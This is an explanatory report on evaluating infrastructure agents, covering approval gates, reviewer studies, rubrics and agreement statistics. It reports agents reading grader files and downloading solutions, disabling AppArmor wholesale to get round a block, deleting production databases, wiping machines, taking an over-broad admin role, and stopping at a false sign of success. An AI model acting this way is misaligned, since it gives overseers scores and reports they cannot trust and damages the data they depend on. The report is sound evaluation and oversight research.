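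An automated test could easily reward the wrong plan. A verifier that checks whether the database is running and encrypted would pass the empty replacement. A company policy requiring every database to be encrypted would also pass it, and would fail the original database that holds all the orders. To detect the data loss, the verifier would have to place known records in the database before the run and look for them afterwards. A person scoring the run should also distinguish an agent that warned about the replacement from one that mentioned only encryption, even if both proposed the same plan.

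### Agents that stop before the work is done

*InfraBench* measured how often agents leave a repair unfinished. It tested 18 configurations, each pairing an agent program such as Claude Code with a particular model. The 12 tasks included restoring power to a server, removing a dead machine from a database cluster and deploying a storage system. Each configuration attempted every task three times, starting each time on a freshly built system. The agents had full administrative rights, usually 30 minutes and no human help. For most tasks, the verifier then ran several checks on the state the agent had left behind.

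Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. Claude Code with the model Fable 5 did best, but it completed only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. On two of the 12 tasks, none of its three attempts was perfect. The 77.8% matters more to someone who runs the agent once on a live system, because the average includes credit for partial repairs.

The partial credit gives more weight to difficult checks. A check's weight is (1 − *p*) + 0.1, where *p* is the share of all attempts that passed it, so a check that every attempt passed counts for 0.1 and one that none passed counts for 1.1. In one example, an agent passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest, and its score falls from 0.875 with equal weights to about 0.53. This keeps easy checks from hiding an important omission. But the weights depend on which agents took part, and an unfair check can get a high weight because few attempts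 pass it.

*InfraBench* also sorted its checks by the kind of work they test:

| Kind of check | What it tests | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The service works and its data is consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | No old settings, leftover files or open incident records remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

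Each kind of check comes from a different mix of tasks, so these rates do not cover the same attempts at every stage. The durability total of 162 results is small, since three checks, each covering all 54 attempts at a task, would be enough to produce it.

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, the agent had to correct the settings of Slurm, which schedules jobs on computing clusters, and 188 of 432 checks passed. The other used Pelican, a platform for sharing research data, and only 1 of 54 checks passed. The Slurm task supplies almost 90% of the checks, so it dominates the combined rate, which would be about 23% if the two tasks counted equally. *InfraBench* rightly presents this as a weakness found in its own tasks, not as an estimate for agents in general.

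The Pelican task came from a real incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity did not match the central registry, so users could not get their data. Some agents saw that the registry described the server as "approved" and stopped without checking the cryptographic key behind that status. Others corrected the key but cut off a neighbouring server. The better attempts restored access to the data and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but failed the last one because they left behind a marker recording that the incident was still open.

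A reviewer should confirm that the agents knew about that marker, or could reasonably have found it, before blaming them for the 53 of 54 attempts that failed the check. *InfraBench* sensibly keeps its verification rules out of the agents' instructions, but the same arrangement led SWE-bench to fail correct solutions for not meeting requirements that nobody had stated. The check measures something real, since staff at the centre regard closing the incident as part of the job, but the failures could reflect poor communication as much as poor work.

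The other unfinished repairs are harder to excuse. In a network task, an agent could change the running system's settings without saving them to disk, so the fault would return after a restart. In a storage task, the cluster looked healthy again while a hidden setting still slowed its recovery. Fifteen of the 18 configurations left such hidden settings behind in at least one attempt. *InfraBench* attributes such failures to agents commonly stopping when they see a sign of success, without checking what else they had to do.

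For the ninth question, the reviewer needs evidence other than the sign the agent relied on. If the agent says the service is healthy because an alert has cleared, the reviewer can send a real request through the service. If it says it saved the configuration, the reviewer can restart a test copy and check that the configuration is still there. *InfraBench* scores the state of the system rather than the wording of the agent's final message. Its figures therefore show how often an honest report of "the service is working again" would have left something out, but not how often agents make false claims.

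### Why an unflagged command may still be unsafe

*InfraBench* also searched its logs for dangerous actions, using a language model to check commands against seven categories, such as destroying files, disrupting a network or bypassing a protection. Of the 16,511 recorded commands, 27 (0.16%) ended up with a flag. The audit does not show that the other 99.84% were safe.

The logs cover only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and the gaps are uneven. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has no flags, but the logs include only one of its 36 attempts. The audit also recorded only the problems it found, so nobody can tell whether the model examined an unflagged command and judged it safe, misjudged it or never considered it.

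One task gives direct evidence that the audit missed harm. Agents had to recover data from an SQLite database whose latest changes were still in a separate file, the write-ahead log. Opening the database looks like an ordinary first step in diagnosing it, but doing so before copying the log can trigger an automatic cleanup that removes the data the agent is trying to save. Agents made this mistake at least once in 13 of the 18 configurations. The whole audit contains only three flags for destroying files, so it cannot have flagged most of these cases as destructive.

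In 22 of the 27 flags, the agent was probing the test itself, usually by listing the directories where the verifier might be. One configuration ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores, and another twice downloaded the published solution. These actions threaten the validity of the scores more than they threaten the infrastructure. *InfraBench* disclosed the actions but kept the affected scores.

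Of the three flags for destroying files, one was for an agent that deleted live copies of a database's data, and another was for an agent that wiped a machine to force it back into its cluster. The remaining two flags were for bypassing a protection. In both cases, the agent had to deploy a storage system on seven machines, and AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program can access, blocked one component. Both agents disabled AppArmor broadly, while agents in other attempts changed only the rule responsible.

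One of those two configurations, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, was also the only configuration to average a perfect score on that task, so all three of its attempts got full marks, including the one that disabled the protection. The verifier confirmed that the storage system worked, but reviewers could see how the agent had achieved this only by reading its commands.

The flag count also doesn't reflect severity, since listing a directory and wiping a machine each count as one. Flags are a good place for a reviewer to start reading, but the reviewer should still ask the nine questions about a run with no flags if its actions could do serious damage.

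### What a program can settle first

A reviewer can leave much of the checklist until a program has ruled out the obvious errors. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested this approach on 186 Terraform tasks for Amazon's cloud. Each model-written configuration had to pass checks by three programs in order. The first, "terraform validate", checks for syntax errors and settings the provider does not recognise. The second, "terraform plan", works out what Terraform would do and catches problems such as references to resources that do not exist. The third, Open Policy Agent, compares the result with written rules, such as a requirement that a storage bucket have a particular setting.

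GPT-4o, working without documentation or a second try, passed all three stages on 41.4% of the tasks. It failed 76 tasks at validation, 15 at planning and 18 at the policy stage. The newer GPT-5.4 passed 62.4% and failed only 28 at validation, but its policy failures rose to 28. According to Jouini, this is because configurations that would once have failed early now reach the last stage. As agents improve, fewer of the plans that human reviewers see should contain errors that a program can catch, and a larger share of the remaining faults should be like the one in the encryption plan, which is valid but harmful.

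The encryption plan would pass validation and planning because Terraform can replace a database. Terraform can also export its plan in a machine-readable format, so a team could write a policy that stops any plan that deletes or replaces a database. The team would then no longer depend on a reviewer noticing "-/+". But the policy would also stop the last step of a proper migration, in which deleting the old database is correct, so a person has to distinguish that deletion from a harmful one.

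Most questions on the checklist divide in this way between facts that a program can collect and a decision that a person has to make:

| Question | A program can establish | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether a request or approval exists | Whether it covers this action |
| Target | The resource's name, owner and environment | Whether the user meant this one |
| Blast radius | Which resources the plan changes or destroys | How much harm that would do to the people who use them |
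| Undoing it | When and where the last test restore succeeded | How much data and time the team can afford to lose |
| Credentials | Which token the agent used and what it permits | Whether the task justified using it |
| Safety checks | Whether the agent used a known skip option or disabled a protection | Whether an emergency justified it |
| Restart | Whether the service still works after one | Whether a temporary repair was enough for now |
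| Cleanup | Which files, resources and alerts remain | Which of them the team still needs, perhaps as evidence |
| Claim of success | Whether measurable claims match the system | Whether the report leaves out something important |

Restart and cleanup checks are the easiest to automate, because a program can easily restart a service and list what remains. Authorisation is the hardest to automate, and permissions fall in between. Even with documentation and three retries, GPT-4o passed only 56% of Jouini's 25 tasks on access rights, compared with 84.4% of all tasks. A program can list the rights a configuration grants, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent needed them.

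A failed policy check is not always the agent's fault. With documentation and retries, GPT-4o still failed 14 tasks at the policy stage. When Jouini showed it the text of the rules, it passed 11 of them. Many of those rules required a specific name, such as calling a bucket "example", that the task had never mentioned. The other three failures came from errors in the benchmark. Two rules contradicted themselves, and one checked the wrong place for the answer. A team that counts policy failures as unsafe behaviour should therefore have a person read a sample of the failures, along with the rules that produced them.

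## Human approval while the agent is running

When an agent has copied the shop's orders to an encrypted database and is about to delete the old one, an approval gate lets a reviewer decide whether to allow the deletion before it can do any damage.

### One deletion at the gate

The gate needs a rule for when to stop the run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one with three steps. Deny rules block some actions, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. An action's risk depends on whether the team could undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Reading the old database's settings would pass, while deleting the database would go to a reviewer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other possible triggers, including sensitive data and low agent confidence, though the confidence trigger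 gives little protection when the agent is confident but wrong.

The reviewer then needs enough information to judge the request. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, the approval gate shows who made the request, the agent's rationale, the exact arguments of the command and a preview of what it would change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes how to undo the action. For the old database, a good screen would also show when somebody last queried it and whether its records match those in the new database. A program should collect these facts directly, because the agent's rationale may leave out whatever the agent got wrong.

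The simplest gates let the reviewer only accept or reject a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys existing gates, also found some that let the reviewer attach comments or changes. Here the reviewer might edit the command so that Amazon saves a final snapshot before deleting the database, or take over and delete it personally. When the reviewer edits an unsafe command to make it safe, the evaluation should count the unsafe proposal against the agent and credit the reviewer with the fix.

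If the reviewer accepts, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties the approval to a fingerprint of that exact command, so the agent cannot use it to delete a different database. The approval also expires, because the facts the reviewer saw on the screen can go out of date. For example, if an engineer switches the shop back to the old database an hour after the review, the same deletion would cause an outage.

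If the reviewer rejects the command, the agent will usually look for another way, which may be safer or may still delete the database, for example by removing it from the Terraform file. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore includes a "circuit breaker", which hands the incident to a person after repeated denials or failed repairs. If nobody answers the request, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests notifying the reviewer again, falling back on a safe default (here, leaving the database alone) or aborting.

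The log should record the proposed command, what the reviewer saw on screen, the decision and any reason for it, who decided, how long they took and what finally ran. Without a record of the screen, nobody can later tell a careless approval from a reasonable decision based on bad information.

### Commands, plans, risk tiers and shadow operation

A reviewer who approves single commands judges something concrete but sees only one step at a time. Each step of the migration is reasonable on its own, but the danger is that the agent deletes the old database before anybody has compared the records. Approving the whole plan instead lets the reviewer see the order of the steps and reject a bad approach before it starts, with fewer interruptions.

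An agent may depart from its plan, particularly when a command fails. Terraform offers more certainty than a plan in the agent's own words because it can save a plan to a file and apply exactly that file. It rejects the file if its record of the infrastructure has changed since then. But this covers only changes made through Terraform, so the team still needs a gate for anything the agent does outside the plan.

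Some companies require human approval before infrastructure code enters production. TechTarget's *IT orgs cautiously try AI agents for infrastructure as code* reports that the consulting firm EY lets a coding agent change code fairly freely, but deploys none of it until a person has reviewed it. This works only if the reviewer understands the code. Heinan Cabouly, who leads an infrastructure team at a medical device company, found that agents repeatedly invented variables that standard validation would have passed. He now requires his engineers to explain what Amazon's cloud does with every setting.

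Risk tiers reserve human attention for the actions that could do most harm. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets them by both action and environment:

| Agent's action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
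| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

Under these rules, the agent could not request approval to delete the old production database, so an engineer would have to delete it. Applying the tiers also requires knowing which environment a resource belongs to, so the gate cannot rely on a guess like the PocketOS agent's.

An approval gate must also cover changes to its own settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, lets agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a write there could change the agents' permissions.

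*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that teams consider automatically approving any type of action that users always approve. This would cut many pointless prompts, but reviewers who have stopped reading the prompts also approve everything. A team should first seed some faulty actions of that type and see whether the reviewers reject them.

In shadow operation, the agent proposes changes and people apply all of them, as at the "assist" level in *PegasusAI Studio*. This lets an evaluator try an agent on live incidents at little risk and compare its proposals with what the engineers did. Red Hat's chief product officer, quoted by TechTarget, expects companies to move from approving single actions to supervising workflows, and to allow full autonomy only for systems with a good track record. Shadow operation could provide the first part of that record.

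Human approval cannot supply all the evidence needed to evaluate an agent. When an engineer overrides the agent's proposal, the system follows the engineer's choice, so nobody learns how the agent would have handled the consequences of its own. Engineers who have seen the proposal may simply carry it out, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of its quality. Evaluators can avoid this second problem by having engineers write down their own choice before they see the agent's.

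### Testing an agent together with its reviewer

To find out what a reviewer adds, testers can run the same scenarios with three kinds of approval gate: one that accepts everything, one where a person decides, and one where a program or a model grader decides. The first represents the agent working alone, but keeps the gate so that the prompts and pauses are the same and only the decisions differ. Reviewers should not see the same scenario twice, because they would remember the fault.

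Runs with and without a reviewer will diverge after the first rejection, so testers have to compare whole runs and repeat them. The harm prevented is the harm rate for the agent alone minus the rate with the reviewer, judged from the traces and the final state of the infrastructure. Counting correct rejections would overstate the harm prevented, since the agent may do the same damage another way. Testers also need to measure the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocked, the share of tasks completed and the minutes the reviewer spent. For outages, they should also measure how long the agent waited for approval, because a 20-minute wait makes the outage 20 minutes longer.

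Suppose agents send a reviewer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones:

- harmful requests rejected: 0.60 × 10 = 6
- harmless requests rejected: 0.02 × 990 ≈ 20
- harmful requests approved: 10 − 6 = 4

The reviewer makes about 26 rejections, and only 6 of them (23%) are right. Those 6 rejections stop six of the ten harmful actions, and if those actions were deletions of production data, stopping them would be well worth 20 unnecessary interruptions. A manager who looked only at the share of rejections that were right might conclude that the reviewer was a nuisance and remove the gate. The other four harmful actions are among 974 approvals, where a spot check would probably miss them.

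At 30 seconds per request, the reviewer spends 500 minutes, or about 83 minutes for each harmful action stopped. Suppose the team requires approval for only the 100 riskiest requests, and these include eight of the ten harmful ones. At the same rates, the reviewer would stop about five harmful actions and reject two harmless ones in 50 minutes. This would save seven and a half hours but let through roughly one more harmful action. The reviewer might also judge requests more accurately with fewer of them to review, but the team would have to test that.

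With only ten harmful requests, the catch rate is very uncertain. If a reviewer catches six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%.

### Why an approval rate cannot show careless review

The reviewer in this example approved 97.4% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports almost the same figure for real users, who approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says the high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

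They may well do so, but the approval rate alone cannot show it. A perfect reviewer in the example would reject only the ten harmful requests and approve 99%, more than the original reviewer's 97.4%. Someone who rejected 26 requests at random would also approve 97.4%, but would have only about a one in four chance of catching any of the harmful ones. Evaluators can tell these reviewers apart only if they know which requests were harmful. Anthropic's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because each session included a planted dangerous command.

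Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to plans. Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. Plans do give people more to consider, but a user may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature or a simpler design. Rejecting bad plans also prevents some bad commands from reaching a prompt. The gap between the two rates therefore does not show how much less carefully people read commands.

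Users' settings are clearer evidence that people find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also found that 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users had not turned off in these ways.

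In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default on several plans. A model blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case at Anthropic, an agent told to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full administrative control, and the model blocked the action.

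Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real sessions from May and June. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the score for deleting rows from a production database.

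This is the closest available comparison of human and automatic approval, but it is not the three-way test. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic does not give the share of all sessions that were flagged in each mode, so readers cannot calculate the overall harm rates. A model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out harmless actions that were blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

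### How developers supervise agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers described setting limits on the agent beforehand, planning the task with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. They put most of their effort into planning and reviewing, and rarely watched the agent while it worked.

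Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had already divided the work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly and which were easy to check afterwards. Correcting an agent midway also worked badly. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Stopping and restarting is less useful with infrastructure, where the interrupted agent may leave a half-finished change in a running system.

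When reviewing, participants often took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They also relied on passing tests, skimmed for anything odd and trusted the agent more in areas they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the lines "looked legit". Similarly, a reviewer may read and approve the configuration of an unfamiliar cloud service without knowing what a mistake would look like.

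Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave agents fairly small coding tasks. The study shows what some heavy users do and why. It did not measure how many errors they missed, and it provides no evidence about how operators supervise an agent that is repairing a live cluster.

### Supervising actions or designing the checks

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people have to supervise agents during execution. Testers cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and reviewing the output can miss errors or come too late to undo them. But Mitchell and colleagues think current methods of supervision wear people out. Users who answer repeated prompts stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills they need to recognise a bad action. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge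 described the same problem in industrial automation, where operators had less and less practice for the rare moments when they had to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth explanations for poor actions. This is plausible, but their paper does not demonstrate it. Part of their evidence for weak oversight comes from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

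The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include grouping related actions into one review, letting programs check what needs no judgment, rotating reviewers, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from a quick approval. They would also monitor reviewers for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Review times also fall as reviewers gain experience, so a better test would be to plant faults and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that any such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

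The website Infrastructure as Code prefers "humans on the loop", where experts add value by building the platforms, tests and limits within which agents work, rather than by inspecting each change. It compares this to when engineers stopped handling every software release by hand and instead improved the delivery system, which made later releases safer by default. It responds to the objection that language models are unreliable by arguing that engineers are too, and that companies have always used a mixture of controls to manage this.

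Both sides want automated checks and fewer interruptions. They disagree about whether a person should still approve individual changes that have passed the checks. The answer depends on which harmful actions the checks miss. Checks work well for harms that someone can describe in advance, such as deleting a production database. Neither approach would do much to stop a harmful command that looks routine, such as opening the SQLite database too early in *InfraBench*, which most reviewers would probably have approved.

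Human approval adds most when the decision depends on facts outside the system, such as whether the company still needs its old orders. The case for letting the agent act without approval of each decision is stronger for routine changes that the team can easily reverse. But Bainbridge's problem also applies to the people who design the checks. If they deal with live systems only when the checks fail, they will be badly out of practice when that happens. Neither source reports a trial comparing the two arrangements, as the three-way test would.

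### Agents that ask for help

An approval gate interrupts an agent whether or not the agent has detected a problem. An agent can also stop and ask for help on its own, but this works only if it recognises what it does not know. Most tests of this ability use coding or office tasks.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 database-query and coding tasks. Agents could ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that revealed a missing fact only when asked about it. Most of the gaps appeared only once the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the query tasks, but 11% when given only the written instructions.

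The benchmark scores the questions with two measures. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. "Ask-F1" combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. This prevents agents from doing well by asking about everything. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts supplied and then when it had to ask for them:

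| Model | Queries: all facts | Queries: had to ask | Ask-F1 | Coding: all facts | Coding: had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The fall is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four only about 14% of the time. The coding tasks also come from SWE-bench Pro, in which OpenAI later found many broken problems. Trinh and colleagues reduced the risk of including broken tasks by choosing ones that strong models could solve with full information and having people audit each one several times.

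Newer models still often ask about things the user has already told them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. On tasks where the agent had to find information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions from all models, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 24% were about something the user had left out. On tasks that involved taking action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first, but in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

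The timing of an agent's questions matters more when it is working on infrastructure than when it is working on a document. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, using 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the halfway point, an infrastructure agent may already have changed the system it is asking about.

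Agents would still need human approval even if they asked better questions. For example, an agent might ask which database to encrypt and then delete it without asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise completion by 15.4 percentage points when the user's goal was unclear, but would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints.

An agent's questions to an operator can have a lasting benefit if someone records the answers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), a support agent asks the operator for knowledge missing from its runbooks, the written instructions for handling known problems. An evaluator could later stage a similar incident and check whether the agent asks the same question again.

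### Sign-off after outages

Few firms have confirmed that they added human sign-off because an agent caused an outage, and the best-known case is disputed. Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access after a December 2025 interruption to its cost-tracking service in one region. It blames a misconfigured role and denies that AI was the cause. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention" in two outages. Amazon denies that a second outage affected its cloud business.

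CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro requests authorisation by default. But the request goes to the engineer using the tool. According to The Decoder, the engineers in these incidents did not need the second person's approval normally required. Peer review would add that second person, although The Stack notes that Amazon has not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

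The evidence for a second rule, in Amazon's retail business, is weaker. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false, and that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon began requiring two reviews of changes to 335 critical systems, for a period of 90 days. That rule would be compatible with Amazon's denial if it covers all changes to those systems, with or without AI.

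After Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's production database, Alexey Grigorev stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands and decided to review every plan himself, Tom's Hardware reports. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on an interview with him, lists the decisions that led to the deletion, including running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts and giving approval to run "destroy". A rule that required only approval would therefore not have saved the database. Reading the full plan might have, because the plan would have listed the production database among the resources to be destroyed.

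## Human scoring of finished runs

After a run ends, a reviewer can read the whole trace and examine the infrastructure as the agent left it, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate sees only what has happened so far. The evaluation's success and harm rates depend on the scores given after the run, so a second reviewer should be able to reach the same scores.

### From trace to score

Before scoring a run, reviewers need the task, the trace and a record of the infrastructure before and after the run. For the shop's database migration, that record would include the number of orders in each database, the encryption settings and the remaining snapshots. A program should collect the record independently of the agent, because the agent's own messages are a poor substitute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a user who read in a web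 agent's log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

The record should also distinguish a query that found nothing from one that failed. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's agent for diagnosing incidents, which makes this distinction. An empty result can count as evidence against a suspected cause if the query covered the right system and period, but a timeout or a refused request can't.

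Some runs fail because the test environment broke. *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, discards runs with network failures or frozen software before annotators see them. With an infrastructure agent, a person should check these runs before discarding them, because the agent may have caused the network failure.

The preparer then hides which agent and model produced the run, along with the scores from the verifier and any model grader. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, two experts who neither built nor validated the tasks review each trace without seeing each other's decisions or the model grader's. The agent's name may also appear in commands and log entries, so the preparer needs to check for it there. An agent's writing style may still reveal its identity, so the team can ask reviewers to guess the agent afterwards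 and see whether they do better than chance.

Reviewers should score the agent's conduct before they learn how the run ended. For example, an agent might delete an old order database without first comparing its records with those in the new one. If no orders happen to be lost, a reviewer who already knows this may score the deletion too leniently.

Two reviewers score each run separately and cite the command or system state behind each score. If they disagree, they can discuss the run until they agree, as in *ParanoiaEval*, or a third person can decide, as in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), another study of computer-use agents. Discussion helps when one reviewer has missed a line in the trace, but the more senior reviewer may simply prevail. Either way, the team should keep the original scores, because it needs them to calculate agreement.

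Double scoring takes a lot of work, so teams often limit it. In *Counsel* (2026), three annotators all labelled the first 15 traces and then divided up the rest. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* had a second annotator label 30% of the traces for three agents, sampled across task categories. A sample spread over the whole project better reveals whether reviewers become stricter or more careless over time.

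Repeated disagreements often mean that the rubric is vague. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters labelled about a fifth of 156 production incidents with a draft rulebook, resolved their disagreements and rewrote the rules. When the researchers later had 31 incidents labelled again, about 90% of the labels matched. A team should similarly test its revised rubric on new runs, and decide in advance which round's agreement it will report. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes several rounds of labelling, from which the researchers kept the one with near-perfect agreement. Picking the best round tends to overstate how well two people would agree on new incidents.

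### A rubric for the database migration

A short rubric for the migration could score the outcome, the route and the side effects separately:

| Part | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Does the shop now run on an encrypted database that holds every order? | Pass or fail |
| Route | Did the agent compare the records in the two databases before it relied on the new one? | 2: fully, before switching the shop over; 1: only partly, or after the switch; 0: never |
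| Side effects | Did the agent avoid deleting, exposing or changing anything outside the task? | Pass or fail, with a list of any damage |

Suppose an agent moves every order and compares the records properly, but opens the new database to the internet because a network rule was blocking it. It passes on outcome, gets a 2 for its route and fails on side effects. Adding these scores would give three points out of four and make the run look fairly good. The agent in *InfraBench* that got full marks after disabling AppArmor would also pass on outcome and fail on side effects.

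Reviewers also need a way to record that they cannot tell whether a run succeeded. Ghosh and colleagues leave a case unscored if the evidence is insufficient, instead of counting it as a success or failure. The evaluation should report how many cases were left unscored, since the runs that did the most damage may be the ones that lack evidence.

The rubric for a diagnosis should state what earns no credit. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly reported that file uploads had failed, but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. Under Ghosh and colleagues' rubric, an agent gets no credit for the exact cause if it only restates the symptoms or names the affected component, but it can still earn credit for direction if it correctly narrows the search.

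Pass-or-fail scoring works better when the rubric can clearly separate passes from failures and somebody will act on the result, as with lost orders or an exposed password. A scale is useful when partial success has value, but each level needs a written description. Without one, a 3 out of 5 may mean "useful start" to one engineer and "half wrong" to another.

*OSReward* combines the two methods. Three annotators first decide whether the agent succeeded. Only successful runs then get a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the actions matched the task and how efficient they were. Skipping failed runs saves work, but an infrastructure evaluation should score side effects in those runs too, because an agent can fail at its task and also delete a database.

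Reviewers disagree a lot on some questions, however carefully the team words them. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused a long run to fail. Pairs of annotators chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. A rubric should therefore ask for the original mistake only if somebody needs to know it. It is usually easier to tell whether the agent deleted something it shouldn't have.

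### Agreement when harmful runs are rare

Two reviewers will agree fairly often even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each reviewer kept the same number of each verdict but assigned them to runs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

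Suppose reviewers A and B judge 100 runs, about half of which are unsafe:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 47 | 3 |
| A: unsafe | 2 | 48 |

A and B agree on 95 of 100 runs. A calls 50 runs safe and B calls 49 safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.50 × 0.51 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

Now suppose that harmful runs are rare:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
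|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 94 | 3 |
| A: unsafe | 2 | 1 |

The reviewers still agree on 95 runs. But A now calls 97 runs safe and B calls 96 safe, so the expected agreement is 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.9324. Kappa falls to (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26.

The lower figure reflects a real problem, because the reviewers agreed on only one of the six runs that at least one of them called unsafe. The reported rate of harm would be 3% if A scored the runs alone and 4% if B did, but these similar rates come from mostly different runs. A reviewer who marked all 100 runs safe without reading them would agree with B 96% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

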